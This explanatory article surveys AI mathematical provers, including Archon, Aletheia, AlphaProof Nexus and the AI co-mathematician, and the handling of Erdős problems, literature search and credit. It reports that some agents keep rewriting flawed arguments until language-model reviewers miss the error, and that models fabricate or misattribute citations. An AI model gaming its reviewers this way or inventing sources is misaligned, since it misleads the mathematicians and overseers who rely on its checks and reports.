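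Archon divides the work between a planning agent and an agent that writes Lean. The Lean agent writes the theorem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof, then fills in the proofs. When it gets stuck, the planning agent looks at the problem afresh and revises the approach. The team separated the two because a long record of failed attempts made a single agent more likely to give up.

The finished project has 19,448 lines of Lean and took about 80 hours of running time, over a hundred times as long as finding the proof. About 15,000 of those lines prove the case of Jensen's theorem that Rethlas used. Jensen's construction relies on earlier papers by Raymond Heitmann and Susan Loepp, so Archon also had to formalize material from those. The papers only outline the central step, an infinite sequence of ever larger rings.

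This work exposed errors that a citation would have hidden. In its first attempt at the construction, Archon assumed that every infinite set smaller than the real numbers is countable, which does not follow from the standard axioms of mathematics. When later steps failed, Archon traced the problem and rebuilt the construction without human help. Heitmann's argument also used Krull domains, a class of rings that Mathlib does not define, so Archon found a proof that avoids them.

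People did little of the mathematics. They chose the problem, downloaded paywalled papers that Archon could not access, and reviewed a 30-line file containing the two definitions and the main theorem. Comparator then confirmed that Archon had proved the theorem using only Lean's standard axioms.

It is unclear whether people told Rethlas which answer to aim for. The team reports that it asked Rethlas to consider both possible answers, but the problem statement in Rethlas's published output ends with an instruction to prove that a counterexample exists. People may have written that line, or Rethlas may have added it after choosing that answer.

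The team also tested how much human advice would have helped. They restarted Archon from a point where three gaps remained, once with a mathematician's written proof outline and once without. Archon finished in 2 hours 12 minutes with the outline and 3 hours 43 minutes without it. It used some of the outline's intermediate results but did not follow the suggested route.

### What happens if the theorem is assumed

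Archon could have saved most of those 80 hours by assuming Jensen's theorem. Lean allows this in two ways. An author can declare the theorem as an axiom, which then appears in Lean's list of the axioms the proof uses. Or the author can make it a condition of the main result, which then reads "if Jensen's theorem holds, there is a weakly quasi-complete ring that is not quasi-complete". The kernel accepts both versions, but here Comparator would reject the first for its extra axiom and the second because its statement differs from the trusted one.

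A conditional proof can still be useful, because the kernel has checked everything except the assumption. But the assumption has to be true exactly as written in Lean, and small slips can make it false. Jensen's theorem requires *P* to be "nonmaximal", meaning it is not the largest proper ideal of *T*. If an agent left out that word, *P* could be the largest proper ideal, and the theorem would imply that some ring *A* with completion *T* shares only 0 with *P*. Every nonzero element of *A* would then have an inverse, so *A* would be a field. A field is its own completion, so *T* would be a field too. The miscopied theorem is therefore false, because the other conditions allow *T* to be the ring of power series in two variables with complex coefficients, which is not a field because *x* has no inverse.

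The shortened theorem is therefore false, and anything can be proved from a false assumption in Lean, so the kernel would accept a proof of either answer to Anderson's question. Rethlas's argument would still be sound, because it uses the theorem only with *P* equal to zero, where the missing word makes no difference. But the kernel accepting the proof would no longer be evidence that the argument is sound, and a person would have to check how the proof used the assumption.

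Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, discuss a related danger, in which Lean accepts a proof whose assumptions differ from those of the prose version. They consider this unlikely but very hard to catch, because people trust a proof that a machine has checked. In their method, a person compares the assumptions and conclusion with the original, which takes time. They warn at the start of the paper that readers should not yet treat any of its proofs as correct.

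Rethlas made a citation error of this kind in its proof about algebraic groups. It needed a theorem from a copyrighted book it could not download, so it cited a theorem in a survey article instead. The survey's theorem does not include the claim Rethlas needed, although the survey's proof cites the right theorem in the book. The verification agent accepted Rethlas's proof even though it is instructed to check that cited statements exist and apply. Human experts identified the correct reference.

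Here the claim was true and only the citation was wrong. If someone had assumed the claim in Lean in the form Rethlas used, the kernel could not have detected the wrong reference. Formalizing the survey's theorem as printed would have revealed the problem, because the next step of the proof would not have followed from it.

### ReasFlow and Turing Agent

Two later systems handle outside knowledge differently. The table compares what each system may search and what checks its proofs.

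| System | What it may search | What checks the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Rethlas | Statements from arXiv, then the web | A second language-model agent |
| Archon | Mathlib, and the web for papers | Lean's kernel |
| ReasFlow | Research literature and a knowledge base of facts and proof strategies | Its own review loop, then a person |
| Turing Agent | Mathlib and CSLib, a Lean library for computer science | Lean's kernel |

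In *ReasFlow*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) present a system that writes whole papers in applied mathematics under a researcher's direction. They argue that theorem search misses much of what mathematicians know, such as which method to try first or which estimates tend to be too loose, so their knowledge base includes such advice alongside theorems. Bad advice mostly wastes time, but a wrong theorem can end up in the proof, and no proof assistant's kernel checks the result.

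He and colleagues report five complete papers produced from short prompts and a few core references. ReasFlow's high scores in their comparison with other systems came from a language-model reviewer, so they are weak evidence that the proofs are correct.

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates a finished prose proof into Lean. Its agents search formal libraries for definitions and lemmas. The system also uses assumptions, but only temporarily. It splits a theorem into smaller claims, checks in Lean that they imply the theorem, and then has to prove each claim.

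Chen and colleagues used it to complete Lean proofs of three results in theoretical computer science from a collection that OpenAI released in October 2026. One of the proofs required about a hundred intermediate claims.

In their tests, Turing Agent translated 143 statements from theoretical computer science into Lean. Lean accepted nearly all of the translations as valid code, but only about 57 to 62 percent preserved the original meaning. An agent that translated a published theorem this way and then assumed it could easily assume the wrong statement, even if it had found the correct paper.

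## Searching the live web: Google DeepMind's Aletheia

Rethlas searched a prepared index of theorems before searching the web. Aletheia, a natural-language prover that Google DeepMind presented in February 2026, searches the live web directly, using Google Search and a web browsing tool. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aletheia works and how web access changed the mistakes it made.

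### How Aletheia works

Aletheia runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers. It has three parts, each making its own calls to Gemini. The Generator writes a candidate solution, and the Verifier checks it. If the Verifier finds the solution correct, Aletheia outputs it and stops. If the solution needs only small repairs, the Reviser makes them and the Verifier checks the new version. If the flaw is critical, the Generator starts again. Aletheia also stops if it reaches a preset limit on attempts.

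Feng and colleagues found that Gemini identified flaws it had missed while writing a solution when it reread the finished solution without the reasoning that had led to it. They suggest that training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

The Verifier is a language model, so human experts did the final checking for most of Aletheia's results. Lean's kernel has since checked at least one strand of this work. Aletheia solved Erdős Problem 1051, which asks whether certain infinite sums must be irrational, and mathematicians then generalized the solution in a paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a system that translated that paper's results into 8,513 lines of Lean with no `sorry` left in the proofs.

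### Citation errors before and after web access

Without tools, the model often made errors, mostly by inventing citations and less often by miscalculating. One question was whether the pretzel knot P(−3, 5, 13) has infinite order in the smooth concordance group. A pretzel knot is a loop with several columns of twists, and this one has columns of 3, 5 and 13 crossings. It has infinite order if no number of copies, joined end to end, gives a knot that bounds a smooth disc in a four-dimensional ball. The model answered by citing Theorem 3.1 of a nonexistent 2013 article on pretzel knots by C. Livingston and S. Naik, with journal, volume and page numbers.

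The model invented far fewer titles and authors after the team trained it extensively to use search and browsing. Internet access alone had not solved the problem, plausibly because a model with a search tool can still cite from memory if it has never learned to look references up. Gemini 3 Flash's outdated imports in Requena and colleagues' prover were a similar failure.

After the training, the typical error was to cite a real paper for a result it does not contain. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the divisors of a number *n*, listed in increasing order. It concerns the number of neighbouring pairs that share no factor except 1, divided by the number of different primes that divide *n*. For *n* = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4) qualify, and two primes divide 12, so the ratio is 3/2. The question is whether this ratio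 grows without limit for almost all *n*.

The model relied on what it called a classical result from a 1976 paper by Galambos. It claimed that for almost all integers, every prime factor after some fixed position is larger than the product of all the smaller prime factors:

```
pⱼ > p₁ · p₂ · … · pⱼ₋₁    for all j > j₀
```

The number 42 = 2 × 3 × 7 fits this pattern from the start, since 3 is larger than 2 and 7 is larger than 2 × 3, but 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 does not, because 5 is smaller than 2 × 3. Galambos's paper exists but does not contain the result. The result is also false, because a typical large number has many prime factors, and somewhere far along the list three in a row will be so close together that the largest is smaller than the product of the other two.

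The second kind of error takes more work to catch. A title search is enough to expose the Livingston and Naik citation, but a reader has to open the Galambos paper and compare its theorems with the claim. Rethlas's verification agent missed a milder error of this kind, the survey citation in the proof about algebraic groups.

Feng and colleagues call the drop in invented papers substantial, but their discussion of tools gives no error rates. They also warn that even with search, the model tends to fabricate or misrepresent results from real references to claim a solution. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) are more optimistic in Google DeepMind's public summary, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, writing that search and browsing prevent spurious citations and computational inaccuracies. Feng and colleagues' paper supports the weaker claim that training with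 search made one kind of citation error much less common.

The team also gave the model Python, expecting it to reduce wrong calculations, but it helped only marginally. Feng and colleagues take this to mean that Gemini already calculated well, and that further gains may need more specialized tools than Python.

### What Aletheia can do without search

IMO-ProofBench Advanced is a set of 30 problems similar in style and difficulty to those of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aletheia scored 93 percent on it without any tools, and 95 percent with a later base model. In the 93 percent run, it returned solutions to 29 of the 30 problems and scored 96 percent on those. Deep Think alone, with the same base model, reached about 90 percent at its largest computing budget, so Aletheia's lead here did not come from web access. Aletheia also outperformed Deep Think when the two used similar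 amounts of computing, which suggests that the loop of generating, checking and revising helped.

Search should matter little on olympiad problems, but FutureMath Basic, Google DeepMind's internal set of PhD-level exercises, requires more specialized knowledge. Human experts graded the answers, and Deep Think scored about 38 percent with tools disabled, while Aletheia scored about 46 percent. It is unclear whether Aletheia could search in this test, so the 8-point difference may come from Aletheia's loop, from search or from both.

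Aletheia answered fewer than 60 percent of the FutureMath problems, but more than 82 percent of its answers were correct. Feng and colleagues consider its ability to give up one of its most useful features. Many mathematicians would probably accept fewer answers if a larger share were correct, because an expert may need hours to check a research proof.

### Six of ten FirstProof problems

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) presented FirstProof, a set of ten research questions. They had already answered the questions but had not published the proofs, so that AI systems could not look them up. Aletheia attempted all ten twice, with a different base model each time. The DeepMind team pasted in the problem statements unchanged and did not edit the answers. Both runs returned solutions to the same six problems.

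| Problem | Run A | Run B | Experts who rated the better solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question | 4 of 4 |
| 7 | Critical flaw | Correct | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, by majority | 5 of 7 |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | 2 of 2 |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | No solution | No solution | – |

The usually reported score, 6 out of 10, is based on the better answer to each problem from runs A and B. Run A alone solved four problems, and run B alone solved five. A solution counts as "correct" if an expert would consider it publishable after minor revisions.

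Aletheia's own team organized the evaluation. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, call it a limited study and acknowledge that other experts at Google helped with grading. FirstProof's organizers did not grade any answers to this first set. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), they treated the set as an informal experiment and used what they learned to design a graded benchmark of four systems.

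Other systems solved some of the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model, had solved Problems 9 and 10 in the organizers' own tests. An internal OpenAI model produced solutions to Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 that experts reportedly consider correct. Aletheia had returned nothing on two of those five problems. OpenAI acknowledged that people had given its model some guidance but did not disclose what it was.

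Aletheia could not have copied these solutions from the web, but it could have looked up theorems to use in them. The two runs compare base models rather than tools, so they do not show how much search helped. A sketch of the solution to Problem 1 was online, yet Aletheia returned no solution to it in either run, which suggests that finding a relevant page is not always enough.

Problem 7 was the hardest of the six for Aletheia. It had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book, and Aletheia used about ten times as much computing on it as on any earlier problem. The failed solution from run A shows a limit on using the web to check proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 had to find the solution's well-hidden mistake about multiplicity. The model had trouble proving that the step was wrong, partly because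 counterexamples to it are hard to find online. The researchers then made the task easier by removing a second argument that depended on the first and telling the model about an assumption that specialists in the area normally leave unstated.

### Comparing Aletheia with Deep Think

Feng and colleagues also gave Deep Think some of the problems that Aletheia had solved, including thirteen from Aletheia's earlier run on 700 Erdős problems. Both systems used the same base model, but Deep Think used about twice as much compute per problem. It solved eight of the thirteen.

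Aletheia had found already published solutions to five of the thirteen problems, and Deep Think solved only one of those five. Deep Think solved seven of the other eight, for which Aletheia had produced its own arguments.

| How Aletheia answered | Problems | Solved by Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Found a published solution | 5 | 1 |
| Produced its own argument | 8 | 7 |

One would expect this pattern if search mainly helped Aletheia find existing solutions and the base model could do most of the original reasoning without search. But thirteen problems is a small sample, and the team chose them because Aletheia had solved them, which puts Deep Think at a disadvantage. Deep Think also lacked Aletheia's loop, and it is unclear whether it could search. A cleaner test would run Aletheia on the same problems with and without search.

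A second comparison used the prompts behind five research papers to which Google's models had contributed. Deep Think essentially reproduced the contribution for three papers, though in one case with a weaker bound. It failed on all three prompts for a paper about eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia had produced all the mathematics in that paper without human help, using methods from algebraic combinatorics that were unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had posed the problem. The methods may have come from the web or from its training data.

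### AlphaProof Nexus: open problems without the web

AlphaProof Nexus is a formal prover that Google DeepMind presented in May 2026. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on all 353 open Erdős problems that Formal Conjectures had formalized in Lean at the time. It solved 9, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each.

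The user supplies a Lean file that contains the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro plans an argument and edits the file. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any errors. If gaps remain at the end of a session, work continues in a new one. The full system can send unproved steps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof or a disproof, or reports failure. It also keeps a shared pool of partial proofs, which a cheaper Gemini model ranks so that later sessions tend to start from the more promising ones. Before a finished proof is accepted, a separate program confirms that the theorem has not changed and that the proof uses no forbidden axioms.

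Problem 125 shows how the parts work together. It concerns the sums of two whole numbers, one with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …) and the other with only those digits in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The question is whether, for every large *N*, these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N*. They do not, and the proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4. In the attempt that Tsoukalas and colleagues publish, AlphaProof proved three of Gemini's four subgoals. Gemini broke the fourth into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof then proved everything that was left.

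Tsoukalas and colleagues list only two tools for the full system, AlphaProof and `search_replace`, a command that only finds and changes text in the Lean file. The system has no tool for searching the web, research papers or even Mathlib. It can use Mathlib's lemmas because the file imports them, but Gemini has to produce their names without looking them up and rely on Lean's errors when it gets one wrong. A user can supply background reading, though the team describes the nine solutions as autonomous.

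Even the simplest version, with no AlphaProof and no shared pool, later solved the same nine problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the simplest version with smaller Gemini models solved any. This suggests that success depended mainly on a strong language model working with Lean's feedback.

A strong prover can therefore solve some open problems without the web. Besides the Erdős results, the same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences and settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about fifteen years. But Gemini had learned a great deal of mathematics in training, so the system could still draw on the literature without searching the web.

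The experiment also cannot rule out that search would have helped with the 344 unsolved problems. For several of them, the best partial proofs relied on lemmas that Gemini called established results from the literature. The team found that these results were invented, like the article on pretzel knots. They did less damage here because each invented lemma still had a `sorry` in place of a proof, so the system could not count the problem as solved.

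A literature search might have shown sooner that these lemmas had no source. It might also have found a real theorem to replace them, but the prover would still have had to prove that theorem in Lean, as Archon did with Jensen's. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their successes cluster in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is mature and problems often split into manageable steps. Provers also have less need in those areas for results from outside the library.

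The success rates of AlphaProof Nexus and Aletheia on Erdős problems are not comparable, because Aletheia used an older Gemini model, worked from problem statements written in prose, and attempted a different, larger set.

### The AI co-mathematician: looking up exact statements

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, also from May 2026, does search the literature. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) presents it as a workspace in which a mathematician directs a team of agents. The system uses neither Aletheia nor AlphaProof, and it writes its proofs in prose.

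One of its agents specializes in reviewing the literature. It first runs a broad search for relevant papers, then uses web and literature tools to find the exact statements and proofs of the results it needs. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around the corners of a corridor. The agent looks for papers that prove upper limits on the area and extracts their methods. Other agents later review the written report and can check its references as well as its logic.

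The most direct evidence that this helps comes from a representation theory problem in an internal benchmark of 100 problems. The co-mathematician solved it using exact theorem statements that it retrieved from relevant papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think tried more general theorems from the right area, but without access to the papers they could not match the theorems' conditions to the problem's assumptions. Here, search prevented the kind of mistake that Aletheia's model made with Galambos, because the system worked from the theorem's text instead of a vague memory of it. This is a single example, and the developers selected it.

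The mathematician Semon Rezchikov used the system on a technical question about Hamiltonian systems, which describe motion in physics. He supplied some papers, and the literature agent found further properties to watch for. The system ran follow-up searches for precise details about those properties, then passed the problem and this background to Deep Think, which proved the key lemma. Rezchikov said that other AI systems had failed on the same prompt, but Zheng and colleagues caution that one informal comparison is weak evidence.

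On FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard research-style problems, the co-mathematician solved 23 of 48, or 48 percent, a record at the time. Its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19 percent. Search may account for part of that gap, but the co-mathematician also had up to 48 hours per problem, several parallel lines of work, repeated reviews and no limit on how much text it generated. Models in the standard test get a Python interpreter and a fixed limit on generated text.

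When an agent cannot repair a flawed argument, it sometimes keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer detect the error. This weakness matters for any prover whose checker is a language model. Zheng and colleagues report that this is fairly rare, but that people can also find the resulting arguments hard to untangle. They also warn that mathematicians tend to associate good typesetting with careful reasoning, while language models typeset flawlessly whether or not the proof is right.

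## Solved or found: AI and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, many only a line or two long. In late 2025 AI developers and hobbyists began giving them to language models in bulk, and Aletheia and AlphaProof Nexus each attempted hundreds. Some of the questions already had published answers that hardly anyone knew about, so when a system gives a correct answer, working out where it came from can take longer than checking that it is correct.

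### What "open" means on the Erdős problems website

Erdős scattered his questions across more than 1,000 papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in 2023 because he struggled to keep track of which ones had been solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he put the list online mainly so he could reach it from anywhere, and thought perhaps nobody else would use it. Where Erdős had stated a question ambiguously, Bloom worked out the most sensible version.

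The site marks a problem "open" when Bloom knows of no solution. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025), the label means in practice roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. It doesn't mean that experts have recently tried to solve the problem.

A solution can stay hidden because its author never knew that Erdős had asked the question. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, apparently without its authors realizing it. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to the conjecture in Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Erdős also lost track of his own work. The answer to Problem 333 follows from a theorem that he and D.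 J. Newman published in 1977, before he asked the question.

Between January 2024 and August 2025, Bloom changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved. For some of these, someone had only rediscovered or verified an old proof.

### The October 2025 announcement

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came upon Problem 339 while browsing Bloom's site one evening in October 2025. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used GPT-5 to search the literature for solutions to the listed problems. GPT-5 found published solutions to 10 problems that the site listed as open, and published partial progress on 10 more. At the end of October, the site still listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

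Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Many readers took this to mean that GPT-5 had proved them. Bloom objected publicly that the post misrepresented what had happened, because GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about. Weil then deleted the post. OpenAI's November paper, which Weil co-authored, correctly describes the finds in a chapter on literature search. The new results that Sawhney and Sellke obtained with GPT-5 are in a separate chapter.

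The ten finds were useful even though they were not new proofs. Sawhney and Sellke point out that mathematicians can waste effort on a problem somebody has already solved. A keyword search often misses the existing solution, because it may use different terms from the question. Bubeck and colleagues credit GPT-5 with matching the underlying concepts instead of the words.

A second false claim followed on Christmas morning. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had been working through batches of Erdős problems with his friend Liam Price, posted a GPT-5.2 proof for Problem 333. He said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved fully autonomously that no human had solved before. Within hours another user pointed to the 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked the site's users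 to put more effort into searching the literature on open problems.

The correction came quickly because another AI system, Aletheia, had found the 1977 paper earlier that month, and Google DeepMind's team knew about it.

### Aletheia's run on 700 problems

Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on all 700 problems the site then listed as open. They had too few experts to read 700 answers, so they relied on Aletheia's own verifier to narrow them down.

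| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, full or partial | 4 |

Most of the mathematicians on the team were not specialists in the relevant fields. They first quickly narrowed the answers to 27, accepting that some of their judgments would be unreliable. A smaller group of specialists then examined those 27 closely. The team marked 12 of the 212 answers as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

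Of the 200 answers they could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Most of these misreadings came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for example, refers to two ways of combining functions. Bloom's site says which conventions it uses, but nobody had given them to Aletheia.

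Sometimes the question was misstated. Aletheia correctly answered Problem 75, which is about infinite graphs, by citing a 2020 theorem. Outside experts then told the team that Erdős had intended a different question. Bloom had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper, but Erdős himself had misstated it there, and a kernel would not have caught this mistake either.

Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to Problem 1051 and disagreed about whether it was correct. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected to a step justified only as standard. They could not resolve the disagreement through discussion, so the paper uses the answer from a later run.

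Of the final 13 answers, five were published solutions that Aletheia had found and eight were its own arguments. Four of those eight problems turned out to have a published solution or something very close to one. The other four results appear to be new. Two are full solutions, to Problems 652 and 1051, and two each answer one part of a problem with several parts.

The number of new results, once as high as nine, fell as people kept searching. In the first public version of the paper, Feng and colleagues claimed five new results and eight solutions already in the literature. In February 2026 they revised these counts to four and nine. They say that every reduction came from sorting out the literature and none from an error in the mathematics. Checking novelty was also the longest and hardest part of the project.

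### Why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate

At most four of the 13 problems count toward the rate at which Aletheia solves open problems. The other nine were already solved, so they show that it can find a published solution or rediscover one. Counting all 13 out of 700 gives about 2 percent, which does not measure how often it solves open problems.

The denominator is also unreliable, because nobody knows how many of the 700 problems were well-posed and unsolved. Some had published solutions, and others probably have solutions in the literature that nobody has found yet. Some are misstated, so a correct answer to the listed question doesn't settle the intended one.

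People also read only the 212 answers that the verifier passed. The verifier may have rejected correct solutions to some of the other 488 problems, and the study provides no way to count them.

Of the 200 answers from this run that Aletheia's verifier approved, 13, or 6.5 percent, were useful. For each of these, people had to read and reject about 14 others. Feng and colleagues published these figures prominently on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They note that claims about AI accelerating science tend to cite only the successes and omit the time people spend checking wrong answers or searching for earlier work.

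### "Subconscious plagiarism" and Erdős-397

The four rediscoveries worried Feng and colleagues more than the wrong answers did. A language model can reproduce an argument from its training data without any sign that it came from a source, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". They searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it had not opened the published solutions, but the logs cover only the run itself, not what the model learned in training.

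Problem 1089 is the most suspicious case. The problem is to find how many points in a high-dimensional space are enough to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but the paper's 1983 sequel, which has almost the same authors and title, appears many times in its log. The team considers this a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism.

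Problem 397 is easier to follow in detail. Write C(2*m*, *m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* objects out of 2*m*, so that C(4, 2) = 6 and C(6, 3) = 20. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of such numbers to equal another product of such numbers, if no number appears twice. Aletheia found infinitely many, one for every whole number *k* from 3 upwards:

```
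left side:    m = k,      2k − 2,   8k² − 8k + 2
right side:   m = k − 1,  2k,       8k² − 8k + 1
```

For *k* = 3 this gives

```
C(6,3) · C(8,4) · C(100,50)  =  C(4,2) · C(12,6) · C(98,49)
```

One can check this without computing the two large numbers. C(2*x*, *x*) is 2(2*x* − 1)/*x* times C(2*x* − 2, *x* − 1), so C(100, 50) is 198/50 = 3.96 times C(98, 49). The other two factors on the left multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400, and those on the right to 6 × 924 = 5,544. Since 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544, the two sides are equal. The same cancellation works for every *k*.

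GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a prover made by the startup Harmonic, later found the same family of solutions. Someone then noticed that the problem was essentially a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A user on a forum for contest problems had called that question "too easy". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies it as Problem 3 of the first day.

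Contest problems and their solutions are widely available online, so both models may well have been trained on this one. They may also have worked it out themselves, as strong contestants are expected to do in an exam. The log and the proof would look the same either way. Aletheia's team could prove from its records that Aletheia had the solution before GPT-5.2 Pro, but the team gave up any claim to priority and concluded that some open Erdős problems are completely elementary.

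Problem 935 is the least likely case of copying. Aletheia solved one of its three parts, and the first version of the paper listed this solution as new. Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, pointed out that he had posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, in a comment on a different problem. The log shows that Aletheia had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the model's training data. The team therefore ruled out this source, but experts already knew the general argument, and the model could have learned it elsewhere.

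### Erdős-728: a proof with no known predecessor

Barreto and Price kept working after their mistake with Problem 333. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. By 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had produced a solution to Problem 728, which Aristotle turned into a Lean proof. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) translates the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics and describes Problem 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by an AI system on its own.

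The problem is to find how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*, *b* and *n* are whole numbers and *a*! · *b*! divides *n*! · (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. Without further conditions, very large values of *a* and *b* give easy examples with enormous gaps. The proof therefore keeps both below a fixed fraction of *n*, and shows that for infinitely many *n* the gap can be close to any chosen multiple of log *n*.

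1. Setting *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k* makes the gap equal to *k*. The condition then becomes that C(*m* + *k*, *k*), the number of ways to choose *k* objects out of *m* + *k*, divides C(2*m*, *m*).
2. One can test this separately for each prime *p*. By a theorem of Kummer's, the number of times *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) is the number of carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*.
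3. The proof therefore looks for an *m* that produces many carries for every small prime, while none of the next *k* numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of one of those primes. Large primes cause no trouble.
4. It counts the values between *M* and 2*M* that fail either requirement. When *M* is large, there are too few of them to fill the whole range, so a suitable *m* exists.

A small case shows how carries determine divisibility. For *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, C(7, 2) = 21 divides C(10, 5) = 252. Adding 5 to itself produces two carries in base 3, where 5 is written 12, and one carry in base 7, so 252 is divisible by both 3 and 7. For *m* = 4, C(6, 2) = 15 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70. Adding 4 to itself in base 3 (11 + 11 = 22) produces no carries, so 70 is not divisible by 3.

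After Problem 333, people on the site searched carefully for earlier solutions. KoishiChan, the user who had posted the correction about the 1977 paper, searched the literature, and Tao found further related papers. Nobody found an earlier solution to Problem 728.

They did find work that used similar ideas. Carl Pomerance had already used Kummer's theorem to show that, for each fixed *k*, the number *n* + *k* divides C(2*n*, *n*) for almost all *n*. Sothanaphan notes that the new proof differs by letting *k* grow with *n* and by handling a more complicated divisor than *n* + *k*. Pomerance then extended his method and obtained similar results. Barreto himself stresses that the AI solutions to this problem and three others closely follow earlier human arguments.

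The claim of novelty for Problem 728 therefore applies to the result and much less to the method. Like the "open" label on Bloom's site, the claim rests on people having looked for an earlier solution and found none. This search was more thorough than usual, but Problem 333 had also looked unsolved because a search failed to find its solution.

### What search does to provenance and credit

If a mathematician wants to know whether a statement is true, a published solution is usually better than a new proof from a model. Referees may have checked it, other papers may build on it, and the reader knows whom to cite. Literature search also prevents embarrassing claims. Barreto would probably not have made his Christmas announcement if he had first run a search like Aletheia's.

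When a system can search, crediting its own reasoning is harder because readers cannot tell from a proof alone where it came from. Problem 652 is a borderline case because Aletheia was apparently the first to answer it, but the answer follows immediately from results already in the literature.

Turning off web access would not settle whether a model solved a problem or found an existing solution, because the model could still draw on its training data. A search at least leaves a record that people can inspect. The team was able to check Problem 935 by reading Aletheia's log. Doubts about Problem 1089 remain because nobody can look up what the model learned in training.

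A different internal Google model proved a stronger version of Problem 75, and the team later found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper. The team had trouble telling from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the proof or taken it from an existing source.

Jiang and colleagues describe PriorProof, which tests whether a proof's techniques already occur in a dated collection of formal mathematics. They caution that a technique missing from the collection may still be old. They also want anyone who claims an AI research result to report how they searched for earlier work, what humans contributed, and any unresolved objections. FirstProof scores attribution separately from correctness in its third batch of problems.

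Some sources that deserve credit are too informal to appear in a literature index. The construction for Problem 935 first appeared in a website comment, and GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Problem 205 resembles a rough argument that van Doorn had posted in a discussion on the same site. A search limited to journals would miss his contributions to both problems.

Feng and colleagues credit the rediscovered solutions entirely to the people who published them first. They also argue that humans should write mathematics papers even when an AI system produced all the mathematics, because only a person can take responsibility for correct attribution. Someone still has to check the attribution, but Bloom reports a growing number of papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system wrote and checked and that no human has read.

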